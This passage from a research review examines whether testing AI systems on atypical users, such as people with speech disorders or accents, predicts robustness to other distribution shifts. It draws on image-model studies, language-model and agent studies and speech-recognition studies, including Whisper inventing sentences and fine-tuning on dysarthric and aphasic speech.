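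Random noise on the CIFAR-10 photographs also broke the pattern when the noise was independent from pixel to pixel. In-distribution accuracy then explained only 44% of the variation, compared with 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs.

Pretraining, in which a model first learns from another, usually larger dataset, can put models on a different line. In a test on wildlife photographs from unfamiliar cameras, pretrained models fell on a different line from models trained only on the wildlife data. But pretrained models that were then trained on CIFAR-10 or satellite images fell on the same line as models without pretraining.

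The relation can even reverse. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models to tell digits below 5 from the rest, using digits whose colour gave a partial clue to the answer. They mislabelled some of the training digits and trained each model until it reproduced every label, including the wrong ones. They then tested the models on correctly labelled digits for which colour was a weaker clue. Models that were more accurate in-distribution were also more accurate on these digits when few training labels were wrong, but less accurate on them when many were wrong.

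Sanyal and colleagues attribute the reversal to how models memorise wrong labels. The relevant features point to the right answer, so a model has to use irrelevant features to reproduce a wrong label. This does little harm until a shift changes the irrelevant features. More training data can make the problem worse because it adds more wrong labels to memorise. In their simulations with noisy labels, larger datasets raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered out-of-distribution accuracy.

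They also trained more than 400 models on satellite images, using a dataset that linked regions to labels. In some runs they corrupted each label with a probability of one half, and the models that memorised all of these labels showed the same reversal. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean, and positive but weaker when the models did not memorise all the corrupted labels. An error rate of one half is extreme, but a dataset of disordered speech could plausibly contain many wrong transcripts, since the transcribers may also struggle to understand the speakers.

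If higher in-distribution accuracy lowers scores on two different shifts, those scores will still rise together, and in-distribution accuracy will still explain their correlation. A negative correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under shift therefore does not by itself support or refute the prediction claim.

### Fifty copies of one image model

Another way to control for in-distribution accuracy is to compare models that have the same accuracy. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) did this early on in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the model's starting values. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points.

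D'Amour and colleagues then tested the copies on damaged versions of the same photographs. On heavily pixelated images, average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, over twenty times as large as on the undamaged ones. One copy might get 17% right and another 22% by luck alone. They call this underspecification. The same training data can produce many models that look equally good, and which one the developer gets depends on chance.

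If some copies had been robust in general, those that did well on pixelated images should also have done well on images with motion blur or low contrast. But the correlations between these stress tests were weak, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. D'Amour and colleagues found the same for 30 copies of BiT, a larger and more accurate model, all of which they had trained further from a single pretrained version.

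These results count against the claim, but only for copies of a model that differ by chance. A buyer usually chooses between systems with different designs and training data, and those systems might differ in ways that affect many shifts at once. Even among the copies, moderate correlations might have gone undetected, because with 50 models an interval that includes zero can also include a correlation of 0.5.

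D'Amour and colleagues also tested ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions from photographs. They compared accuracy across skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). The copies came from the same training process, but accuracy within some skin types varied more from copy to copy than overall accuracy did. A developer could therefore have judged one copy more equitable than another.

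Much of this variation may be sampling noise. It clearly exceeded what chance would produce only for type IV, which had 798 cases (p = 0.03). The p-values for types II, III and V were 0.29, 0.54 and 0.42. Four independent tests would give at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time by chance, and D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory. Type V, the rarest of the four groups, had only 109 cases, too few to say much about it.

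In the same paper, the scores of ten copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. The paper therefore tests one system by patient group and a different system by equipment. Scoring a single set of models on both tests would have tested directly whether a good score on one predicts a good score on the other.

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained three models to answer questions about pictures, forcing them to rely on different visual clues. The models were equally accurate and gave the same answers to most of the training and validation questions, so an ordinary test could not have distinguished them.

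### Thirty-one thousand image models

The best support for the prediction claim comes from a much larger study of image recognition. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) took pretrained networks of nine designs and trained them further on many tasks. They tested over 31,000 resulting models on 172 pairs of datasets, with one in-distribution and one out-of-distribution set in each pair.

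Out-of-distribution accuracy rose in a clear line with in-distribution accuracy for only some of the pairs. For others, models with nearly identical in-distribution accuracy did very differently out-of-distribution, or every model failed, or the two scores had no visible relation. Wenzel and colleagues never saw one score fall as the other rose. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) did, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, and they point out that in such cases developers who choose models by in-distribution accuracy will miss the most robust ones.

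Wenzel and colleagues also asked which measurements help to predict accuracy on a new dataset once in-distribution accuracy is known. For each pair of in-distribution and out-of-distribution datasets, they fitted a straight line predicting accuracy on the second from accuracy on the first, then checked which measurements correlated with the residuals. Accuracy on artificially damaged images added little, as did accuracy on images that an adversary had altered to fool the model. Average accuracy on the task's other out-of-distribution datasets added a significant amount and was the best predictor. For example, developers of a model trained on photographs would learn more about its accuracy on sketches by testing it on clip art than by testing it on blurred photographs.

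Here, one unusual test does predict another beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts. This fits the idea that atypical users, as a natural source of variation, could be better stress testers than artificial noise. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to rely on a convenient substitute. It examines quantities that developers can compute from a trained image classifier before testing it on new data, and finds that those that predict performance on ordinary images do not reliably predict performance on damaged ones.

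We should be careful about extending Wenzel and colleagues' result to atypical users, for three reasons. First, sketches and clip art are both drawings of the same objects, so they may be much more alike than stuttering and traffic noise. Second, a straight line fitted to raw accuracies can leave a shared curve in the residuals, as in the example of the four recognisers. Third, some networks were better than others before the extra training. Their original ImageNet accuracy was one of the strongest remaining predictors after adjusting for in-distribution accuracy, so part of the shared robustness may come from better pretraining.

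Wenzel and colleagues also note that when models had the same in-distribution accuracy but different out-of-distribution accuracy, their ranking out of distribution seemed to vary largely at random from one pair of datasets to another. This fits poorly with the claim, because if some networks were more robust in general, the same ones should have ranked highest each time.

### Following language models through training

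*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct study of partial correlations in language models. It used two families of openly available models: OPT, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and OLMo2, with 7 to 32 billion.

The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "some people are outdoors" follows from "three children are playing in the snow". Boglioni and colleagues used eight datasets and removed the pairs labelled neutral, so guessing would be right half the time. They trained each model on 32, 64 or 128 examples from one of two datasets, SNLI or MNLI, and tested it on that dataset and the seven others.

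Three of the datasets are deliberately difficult. HANS contains sentence pairs on which rules of thumb fail. For example, "the judge next to the lawyer laughed" contains the words "the lawyer laughed", but it does not imply that the lawyer laughed. PAWS contains pairs with nearly the same words in a different order. ANLI contains examples that people wrote to fool earlier models.

After training on 128 examples from SNLI, the largest model in each family had these average accuracies over three runs:

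| Dataset | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT and OLMo2 are within two points of each other in-distribution. OPT leads by 16 points on SciTail, which comes from science exam questions, but OLMo2 leads by 20 on PAWS. A developer who ran only one of these tests could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

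To calculate partial correlations, Boglioni and colleagues saved versions of each model, called checkpoints, during training and measured each checkpoint's accuracy on all eight datasets. For each out-of-distribution dataset, they fitted a flexible curve that predicts a checkpoint's accuracy from its in-distribution accuracy. They subtracted this prediction from the checkpoint's actual accuracy to get a residual, then correlated the residuals for every pair of datasets. Using straight lines instead of curves made little difference.

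Checkpoints that did unexpectedly well on one dataset did not consistently do unexpectedly well on another. The partial correlation was strongly positive for some pairs of datasets and negative for others, and the same pair could be positive for one model and negative for another. The correlations did not become stronger in larger models, and they did not clearly differ between the two training datasets.

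This is evidence against using a single unusual test to stand in for the rest. But the study compares checkpoints of the same model, while the prediction claim is about different systems. Checkpoints from one training run share the same design and pretraining, so the study leaves out differences that might make one system more robust than another. Boglioni and colleagues chose this approach to keep a model's size and quality from distorting the result.

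Chance may also explain some of the changes of sign. OPT's accuracy on PAWS, WNLI and ANLI was close to 50%, so its residuals there would be mostly random variation, and their correlations with other residuals could be positive or negative by chance. The study is also limited because it covers only one task, OPT dates from 2022, and Boglioni and colleagues could not establish whether either family's pretraining data included the test data. None of the eight datasets was designed to represent atypical users.

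### Newer models

Studies of newer language models have found similar results. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on six datasets, with tasks ranging from judging film reviews to answering graduate-level science questions. They asked each question in 24 ways, changing the wording, the worked examples in the prompt or the randomness of the output, or adding meaningless characters. They counted a model as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times, right or wrong.

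Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in this kind of robustness, but that figure pools easy datasets with hard ones, and much of the trend comes from the difference between them. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that robustness comes mostly from mastering a task and that researchers may not need to put so much effort into measuring it separately. A developer usually has to choose between models for one task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in accuracy, but the first gave consistent answers to 78% of the questions and the second to 56%. The tests also covered only mild changes and no closed models.

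In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. They ran ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers work in banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon covers tasks across everyday software. They then altered each task in 12 ways, by removing, adding or corrupting information in the user's request, the task instructions, the earlier conversation or the tool descriptions.

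Models that scored higher on one disturbed benchmark tended to score higher on the other, with a rank correlation of about 0.6 in the published scores. But the share of its undisturbed score that a model lost on one benchmark barely predicted the share it lost on the other, with a correlation of about 0.05. Kimi K3 lost 2.5% on APEX-Agents, the least of the ten models, but 28.1% on Toolathlon, where five models lost less. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 46.6% on APEX-Agents, the most of any model, but 23.6% on Toolathlon, slightly less than average.

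This resembles the example of the four imaginary recognisers, even though both tests used the same 12 kinds of disturbance and only the type of work differed. With ten models, however, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with true values from about −0.6 to 0.7, and each undisturbed score is based on only 25 tasks. The result shows how easily raw scores can mislead, but it cannot rule out a moderate link.

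Xu and colleagues found more agreement when they compared tasks instead of models. After adjusting for undisturbed performance and for which model was running, the partial correlations between the 12 kinds of disturbance ranged from 0.13 to 0.66, and 58 of the 66 intervals excluded zero. So if a model fails a task when the user leaves something out, it is also more likely to fail that task when the earlier conversation contains irrelevant material. Some of this agreement may reflect how hard the tasks are, since one undisturbed run is a rough measure of difficulty. The result could help developers find fragile tasks, which is closer to the detection claim, but it doesn't help them find robust models because the analysis removes the differences between models.

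### What a direct test would need

The comparison sketched earlier, of speech recognisers on speakers with Parkinson's disease, in traffic noise and on ordinary speech, would be a direct test. Adding more shifts, such as cheap microphones and unfamiliar vocabulary, would make it stronger. The researchers should choose the shifts in advance and make them unlike the atypical users' data. Predicting accuracy for speakers with another speech disorder would also be useful but would support a much narrower claim.

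The number of systems matters as much as the number of people. Researchers would need about 30 independent systems to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.5, and about 86 for a correlation of 0.3. Systems that share a design or pretraining data are not independent, so 30 versions of one recogniser would not be enough. The test of 100 image models on blind people's photographs, discussed below, includes enough systems if its models are varied enough.

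Testing on small groups of users would make a real correlation look weaker. Suppose the recognisers' true effective robustness with atypical users has a standard deviation of 3 points, and each recogniser is tested on a different group of 40 people, which adds a sampling error of about 8 points. A true partial correlation of 0.5 would then appear as about 0.18, even if the researchers measured everything else perfectly. Testing every recogniser on the same recordings would remove much of this error.

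Errors in the in-distribution score have the opposite effect and can create a link that isn't there. If that score is a poor measure of a system's general ability, adjusting for it leaves some of that ability in both sets of residuals, which makes them correlate. For many modern systems, it is unclear what the in-distribution test should be, because developers train them on huge, unpublished datasets. Researchers could use several ordinary tests together and check whether the result depends on which ones they include.

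The test would also need to compare accuracy on atypical users with another predictor. Accuracy on speakers with Parkinson's disease might predict accuracy in traffic noise no better than accuracy on speech with artificial echo does. In that case, atypical users would not be especially good stress testers for noise, and developers would need another reason to test with them, such as finding out whether the product works for them. A fair comparison would use equally large tests and judge each predictor by how much it reduces forecast error for systems that the researchers had set aside.

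## Speech recognition for people with speech disorders and accents

Speech recognition is a good place to test the three claims because researchers have recordings of people with many accents and speech disorders and can score any system on all of them in the same way. Existing studies cover parts of the comparison described above, and some of their published figures can be used for further checks.

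### From sound to text

A recogniser first converts a recording into a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each pitch from moment to moment. A neural network called an encoder turns the spectrogram into numbers that describe the sounds, and a decoder turns those numbers into text. In Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, the decoder writes one short piece of text at a time. The probability of each piece depends on the sound and on the text so far:

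P(next piece | text so far, encoded sound)

Some speech recognition systems use the preceding words to help predict the next one. After "put the kettle", for example, "on" is a good guess even if a door slams at that moment. An older system, wav2vec 2.0, turns slices of sound into letters without predicting words this way. Some newer ones, such as Qwen3-ASR, pass the encoded sound to a large language model.

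Different kinds of speech can cause recognition errors at different stages of processing. Slurring makes distinct sounds alike, so "pear" and "bear" may reach the encoder as nearly the same input. An accent shifts sounds consistently, so one vowel can sound like a different vowel in the training data. *Learning from Real Stuttering* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that stuttering involves repetitions, prolongations and blocks. These make the timing of the speech differ from that of the training data. During a long pause, the decoder receives almost no sound, so it relies more on the text so far.

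The usual score is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100%. If someone says "stop" and the recogniser writes "stop the car now", the three added words make the word error rate 300%.

### Accents and dialects

Around 2020, leading commercial recognisers made almost twice as many errors with Black Americans as with white Americans. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The error rate was above 50% in 23% of the Black speakers' recordings and in 1.6% of the white speakers'.

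The gap in accuracy between Black and white speakers seemed to come from how the systems processed sound. The systems' vocabularies contained 98% to 99% of the words each group used, and three public language models predicted the Black speakers' sentences better on average. The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases.

Microsoft's system had the lowest error rate for both Black and white speakers, and Apple's had the highest. A buyer who tested the systems only on white speakers could therefore have found the best one for Black speakers, but would not have learned how poorly it worked for them.

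Newer recognisers have much lower error rates on the recordings that researchers now use, but the gap between groups of speakers remains. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine openly available models on Fair-Speech, a set of phone recordings of Americans reading the same prompts. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group with every model. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, got 8.5% of their words wrong, compared with 2.8% for white speakers.

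Progress with one atypical group does not always extend to another. Whisper large-v3, the largest of the three Whisper models tested, had error rates of 10.2% for Black speakers and 9.4% for white speakers, a gap small enough to be due to chance. But its error rate on Indian-accented speech was 19.0%, higher than the medium model's 13.2% and the small model's 17.6%. About half of large-v3's errors on this speech were added words, many from loops in which it repeated a phrase.

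Closed models are also less accurate on some accents. According to *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026), OpenAI's speech-to-speech model gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of questions correctly for General American voices and 88.1% for Mandarin-accented ones. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026), which covers six English accents, and *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) also report large drops in accuracy on accented speech.

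Much of this doesn't show up on standard tests. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, all nine models that Ginjala and colleagues tested had error rates between 1.5% and 3.5%. The most extreme case was wav2vec 2.0, with 1.8% on LibriSpeech and 32.2% on Fair-Speech. But even for the ethnic group it served best on Fair-Speech, its error rate was about 26%, so testing it on phone recordings from any group would have exposed the weakness. Supporting the detection claim requires cases in which testing on typical speakers would not have exposed the weakness.

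### Invented sentences

Speech recognisers sometimes write sentences that nobody spoke. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Careless Whisper*, using interviews from AphasiaBank, a research collection. Aphasia is a language disorder that follows brain damage, often from a stroke, and people with it tend to pause for longer when speaking. One speaker described calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat. Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller".

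The researchers ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper in the spring of 2023, and it invented text when transcribing 187 of them. They judged 38% of the invented passages harmful because these contained violence, false details about people or relationships, or signs of false authority such as made-up web addresses.

Typical speakers would also have revealed this fault, so the case supports the detection claim less strongly than it seems to. The fault appeared in 1.7% of recordings of speakers with aphasia (about one in 59) and 1.2% of recordings of the control group (about one in 83), and 95 of the 187 affected recordings came from the control group. The usual score, average word error rate, explains better than the choice of speakers why people might miss the fault. An extra sentence in one recording out of a hundred barely changes that average, so a tester has to read the transcripts.

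Pauses seem to matter more than aphasia itself. On average, 41% of the length of aphasic speakers' recordings contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the control group. After Koenecke and colleagues controlled for pauses, the number of words and the speakers' backgrounds, aphasia no longer made a statistically significant difference, although the estimate was still positive.

If pauses are the trigger, developers can test for the fault without any speakers. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) tested Whisper on recordings of noises and natural sounds, for which the correct transcript is empty. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such recordings, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Such recordings trigger the fault far more often than interviews with aphasic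 speakers do. However, someone has to think of running this test, whereas a person who pauses for several seconds can reveal the fault without anyone planning to look for it.

By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 recordings still made it invent text. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI invented nothing comparable on any of the 187. This comparison is biased, because the researchers had chosen recordings on which Whisper failed, and another system might fail on different ones. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that Whisper still writes sentences for audio without speech. It adds that developers trained other recognisers, such as Distil-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts, so these recognisers may have copied the fault. They should not count as independent systems when testing whether performance on atypical users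 predicts general robustness.

### Comparing recognisers across conditions

Speech recognition services that do well with typical speakers tend to do well with atypical ones. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared six commercial services on AphasiaBank interviews, using transcripts from October 2023. Every service's error rate was 6 to 10 percentage points higher for people with aphasia. Rev AI had the lowest error rates (12% with aphasia and 6% without) and Microsoft had the highest (17% and 9%). A service that is better overall would do better with both groups, so this pattern does not show that scores with aphasic speakers add information beyond scores with typical speakers.

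Ginjala and colleagues come closer to testing the prediction claim, because they added silence, noise, echo and gaps to the recordings. The table lists eight of the models they tested. The accent ratio is a model's highest word error rate for any accent divided by its lowest, measured on recordings from Common Voice, a large collection of speech recorded by volunteers.

| Recogniser | Error on LibriSpeech | Error on Common Voice | Accent ratio | Effect of added silence |
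|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 1.6% | 7.8% | 1.8 | small |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 1.6% | 7.7% | 2.0 | small |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 2.1% | 10.1% | 2.7 | small |
| Whisper medium | 3.0% | 12.6% | 3.2 | errors rise steadily |
| Whisper small | 3.5% | 16.6% | 3.2 | errors rise steadily |
| Granite-Speech 2B | 1.5% | 10.1% | 3.3 | errors rise steadily |
| Granite-Speech 8B | 2.4% | 10.9% | 3.7 | errors rise steadily |
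| Whisper large-v3 | 1.9% | 11.0% | 5.3 | errors rise steadily |

The three models with the smallest accent ratios are also the three that silence hardly affects. LibriSpeech scores would not have identified them, because the model with the lowest error rate there, Granite-Speech 2B, is not one of the three. If performance on atypical users predicts general robustness, we would expect this kind of overlap, even between problems as different as accents and silence.

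But overall error on Common Voice also separates the same two groups, though barely (10.08% for Qwen3-ASR 0.6B and 10.09% for Granite-Speech 2B). So the accent ratio may add nothing to a good measure of general accuracy. Common Voice includes accented speakers, so it is an imperfect control. The eight models also come from only four families, two of which share a Qwen language model, so the pattern comes from very few independent systems.

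A model may do badly on accented speech and damaged recordings for the same reason. Ginjala and colleagues suspect that Granite-Speech compresses audio so heavily that it loses the details needed to handle either. Whisper's trouble with both seems to come from its decoder instead. If so, a developer who fixed one model family would learn little about the other.

Accents and noise can also interact. With moderate background noise, the accent ratio of Qwen3-ASR 1.7B rose from 1.8 to 3.0. Its error rate for Indian-accented speakers rose from 7.8% to 11.3%, while the rate for Canadian speakers did not rise. Testing accents only in quiet conditions and noise only with typical speakers would have missed this. The result supports the detection claim better than wav2vec 2.0's failure on phone recordings does, because the fault appears only when an atypical speaker is recorded in noise.

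Other comparisons seem to show rankings changing completely, though much of this comes from how researchers group and score the recordings. *Talking to Robots* (Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) tested four recognisers on six kinds of difficult speech. Canary-1B had the lowest error rate on noisy speech (19%) and the highest on impaired speech (258%). The 258% comes mostly from recordings of children with cleft lip and palate, many of them single words, on which Canary's error rate was 668%. Canary had the lowest error rate of the four (32.9%) on recordings from a dementia study, which count as impaired speech but also make up half of the noisy category. Because the two categories overlap, comparing them cannot show whether performance on impaired speech predicts performance on noisy speech.

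One of the four, CrisperWhisper, is a version of Whisper designed to transcribe exactly what people say. Its developers' paper, *CrisperWhisper* (2024), reports that it invented nothing harmful on the recordings from *Careless Whisper*, though it got stuck in loops on ten of them. On the dementia recordings, however, its word error rate was 58%, compared with 33% for Whisper large-v3, so fixing one fault evidently doesn't make a recogniser better with every atypical speaker.

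Some of that difference may be an artefact of scoring. Suppose someone says "I, I want, um, tea" and the recogniser writes "I want tea". The error rate is 40% if the reference transcript includes repetitions and fillers, because two of its five words are missing, and zero if it leaves them out. In the second case, a recogniser that wrote down every word would score worse. Mei and colleagues therefore recommend scoring transcripts in several ways and asking the speakers which kind of transcript they want.

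### Adding disordered speech to the training data

Until recently, the training claim was hard to test because researchers had so few recordings of disordered speech. Two of the best-known collections, TORGO and UA-Speech, have 8 and 15 speakers with dysarthria, which is difficulty controlling the muscles used in speech. Google's Project Euphonia has recorded about 3,000 people, but Google has never released the recordings, as Muller, Roberts and colleagues (2026) note in *CANDOR*, a survey and collection of such data. The Speech Accessibility Project, run by the University of Illinois with several technology companies, shares its recordings with approved researchers. *CANDOR* includes part of the project's data, with recordings of 420 people with Parkinson's disease, 311 with ALS, 240 with cerebral palsy, 165 with Down syndrome and 97 who have had a stroke.

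Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024) ran the most informative test, using the Euphonia data, in *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*. They started with Google's Universal Speech Model, a two-billion-parameter model pretrained on unlabelled speech. In the final stage of training, they added about 1,000 hours of disordered speech from 1,246 people to about 100,000 hours of other transcribed speech. The test set had 199 other people with speech disorders, who said phrases that did not appear in the training data.

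They trained the model with six different weights for the disordered speech. The weight set how often disordered speech came up in training, and a weight of zero left it out. If the weights of the other datasets add up to one, disordered speech makes up about 9% of the training examples at a weight of 0.1 and about 91% at a weight of 10. The table gives word error rates.

| Weight | Mild disorder | Moderate | Severe | Ordinary US English | LibriSpeech, easier part | LibriSpeech, harder part |
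|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 29.5% | 48.1% | 13.5% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| 0.001 | 9.7% | 26.5% | 44.5% | 13.5% | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| 0.01 | 8.2% | 21.9% | 35.2% | 13.5% | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 7.3% | 19.6% | 31.3% | 13.5% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| 1 | 10.3% | 23.1% | 33.8% | 13.5% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 15.1% | 29.8% | 42.6% | 13.6% | 2.6% | 4.8% |

At the best weight, 0.1, the model made about a third fewer errors on disordered speech at every level of severity. Accuracy on ordinary speech hardly changed, including in 18 other languages, until the weight reached 10. At that weight, the model did slightly worse on ordinary speech and much worse on mildly disordered speech than with nothing added. It still did better on severely disordered speech, but by only about a third as much as at its best. Mildly disordered speech is closest to ordinary speech, so a model trained on little ordinary speech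 may get worse at both.

The added recordings were of people repeating prompts, but the model also made 26% fewer errors on spontaneous conversation by 29 people with speech disorders. Conversation is faster and less precise than prompted speech and uses a wider vocabulary, so the model had learned more than how to transcribe set phrases.

This experiment is close to the fair test of the training claim described earlier. Every version trained for the same number of steps, so the disordered speech replaced other speech rather than adding to the total. Including it did not help ordinary speakers, so the claim did not hold for them. The only hint of wider robustness is on the harder part of LibriSpeech, where the error rate fell from 4.6% to 4.5% at two of the weights. Tobin and colleagues suggest this could mean better performance on noisier recordings, but a drop of 0.1 points is too small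 to rely on without repeated runs.

These results are very encouraging for developers who want to serve people with speech disorders, because at the best weight recognition got no worse for other users. But that is not evidence of general robustness. Tobin and colleagues did not test traffic noise, cheap microphones or unfamiliar accents, the conditions in which the training claim predicts an improvement.

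### Training on atypical speech alone

The results look different when developers take a finished recogniser and train it further on atypical speech alone. In *Two-Stage Adaptation for Non-Normative Speech Recognition*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this with Whisper large-v3 and Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, using either 7.7 hours of conversation with people with aphasia or single words spoken by people with dysarthria. They then tested the models on atypical speech and on two sets of ordinary speech, FLEURS (short, varied sentences) and TED-LIUM (recordings of TED talks).

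| Recogniser and added training | Atypical speech | FLEURS | TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, aphasic conversation | 40.0% → 27.7% | 4.2% → 4.7% | 4.0% → 2.9% |
| Qwen3-ASR, aphasic conversation | 34.1% → 27.7% | 3.2% → 4.6% | 2.3% → 5.2% |
| Whisper, dysarthric words | 113.3% → 37.1% | 4.2% → 6.3% | 4.0% → 4.6% |
| Qwen3-ASR, dysarthric words | 78.4% → 34.8% | 3.2% → 8.3% | 2.3% → 14.6% |

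Performance on ordinary speech got worse in seven of the eight comparisons. The worst case was Qwen3-ASR on TED talks, where the error rate rose more than sixfold after training on dysarthric words. This may have happened more because the training data consisted of single words than because the speech was dysarthric. A model trained only on single words could lose some of its ability to transcribe long sentences, whoever speaks them.

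The exception is that Whisper made 28% fewer errors on TED talks after training on aphasic conversation. This result alone fits the training claim, but training on the same recordings made Qwen3-ASR worse on the same talks and Whisper slightly worse on FLEURS. Jiang and colleagues also did not compare this with Whisper trained on 7.7 hours of ordinary conversation, which might have helped with the talks just as much.

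Together with Tobin and colleagues' results, this suggests that the mix of ordinary and disordered speech in the training data matters a great deal. With plenty of ordinary speech, a large recogniser can learn disordered speech without losing accuracy elsewhere. But the two experiments used different models and amounts of data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Who gains, and on which sentences

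*Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, by Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), describes an entry in the second Speech Accessibility Project challenge. They further trained Parakeet, a public speech recogniser, on about 950 hours of speech from over 1,100 people with speech impairments. Their best entry got 7.8% of characters wrong on the main hidden test, compared with 15.3% for the organisers' baseline.

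To compare levels of severity, the researchers sorted 124 new speakers into four groups by how accurately an unmodified Whisper transcribed them. On sentences absent from the training data, the extra training removed 20% of Parakeet's errors in the mildest group and 27%, 36% and 41% in the three increasingly severe groups. In the most severe group, the character error rate fell from 52% to 31%, which was still by far the highest of the four.

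Much of the improvement depended on familiar sentences. The project's speakers often read the same prompts, so a new speaker may say a sentence that the model has already learned from someone else. For new speakers, training cut the error rate by 84% on known sentences (from 16.2% to 2.6%), but by only 35% on new ones (from 9.9% to 6.4%). Known sentences are often short commands, but sentence length explains only part of the difference. The larger gain on known sentences may help a voice assistant that hears the same commands every day, but it is not robustness to unfamiliar speech.

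Nguyen and colleagues also tried many small changes to their system. Several left the overall error rate about the same but made results worse for slow or severely affected speakers. The overall rate covered only people with speech impairments, so even a test of only atypical users can hide worse results for the most atypical of them.

Their entry had an error rate of 7.9% on the hidden test, compared with 6.1% on their own panel of 41 new speakers. When they reweighted the panel to match the hidden test's mix of conditions, the predicted error rate rose to 6.8%, so the different mix explains roughly 40% of the gap. The rest may come from harder speakers within each condition, which reweighting does not account for.

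Varied training data may help more than data that closely match the target speech. Lu and colleagues generated synthetic stuttered Mandarin with two speech generators, MaskGCT and CosyVoice2, and used it to train several recognisers. MaskGCT's speech was closer to real stuttering and generally worked better when the training data were all synthetic. But when synthetic and real recordings were combined, most recognisers improved more with CosyVoice2's speech, which was less realistic but more varied. This fits the careful version of the training claim, that new data help because they cover many ways of speaking, but the test speakers all stuttered, so the result may not extend to other speakers.

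### From one condition to another

Training a speech recognition model on one person's speech can make it much more accurate for that person. In *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (2026), training Whisper on 1.4 hours of recordings from one speaker with dysarthria reduced its word error rate for that speaker from 128% to 16%. The claims about robustness depend on how much such training also improves accuracy for other people.

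Training on disordered speech can improve recognition for other people with similar speech. *Cross-Learning Fine-Tuning Strategy for Dysarthric Speech Recognition Via CDSD database* (Xiao, Peng and Zhang, 2025) reports that training on several Mandarin speakers with dysarthria together reduced errors for individual speakers by up to 13% compared with training on each one alone. Jiang and colleagues found something similar for aphasia. Excluding ties, training Whisper on other people with aphasia before adapting it to one person gave better results than direct adaptation for 34 of 44 people. The same was true of Qwen3-ASR for 41 of 46 people.

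Transfer between conditions is less certain. In *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Singh, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Whisper on speakers with Parkinson's disease. It got 10.7% of words wrong for new speakers with Parkinson's, and 39.6% for the eight TORGO speakers, who have cerebral palsy or ALS. Singh and colleagues call this a surprising degree of generalisation, but they do not report how Whisper did on TORGO before this training, so it is unclear how much, if at all, the Parkinson's data helped.

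Some of the gap between the two test sets is also likely to come from how severe the speakers' dysarthria was, rather than from its cause. Half of the eight TORGO speakers had moderate-to-severe or severe dysarthria, and error rates across the eight ranged from 2% to 76%. Among people with Parkinson's, the model's error rate was 30.5% for those most severely affected.

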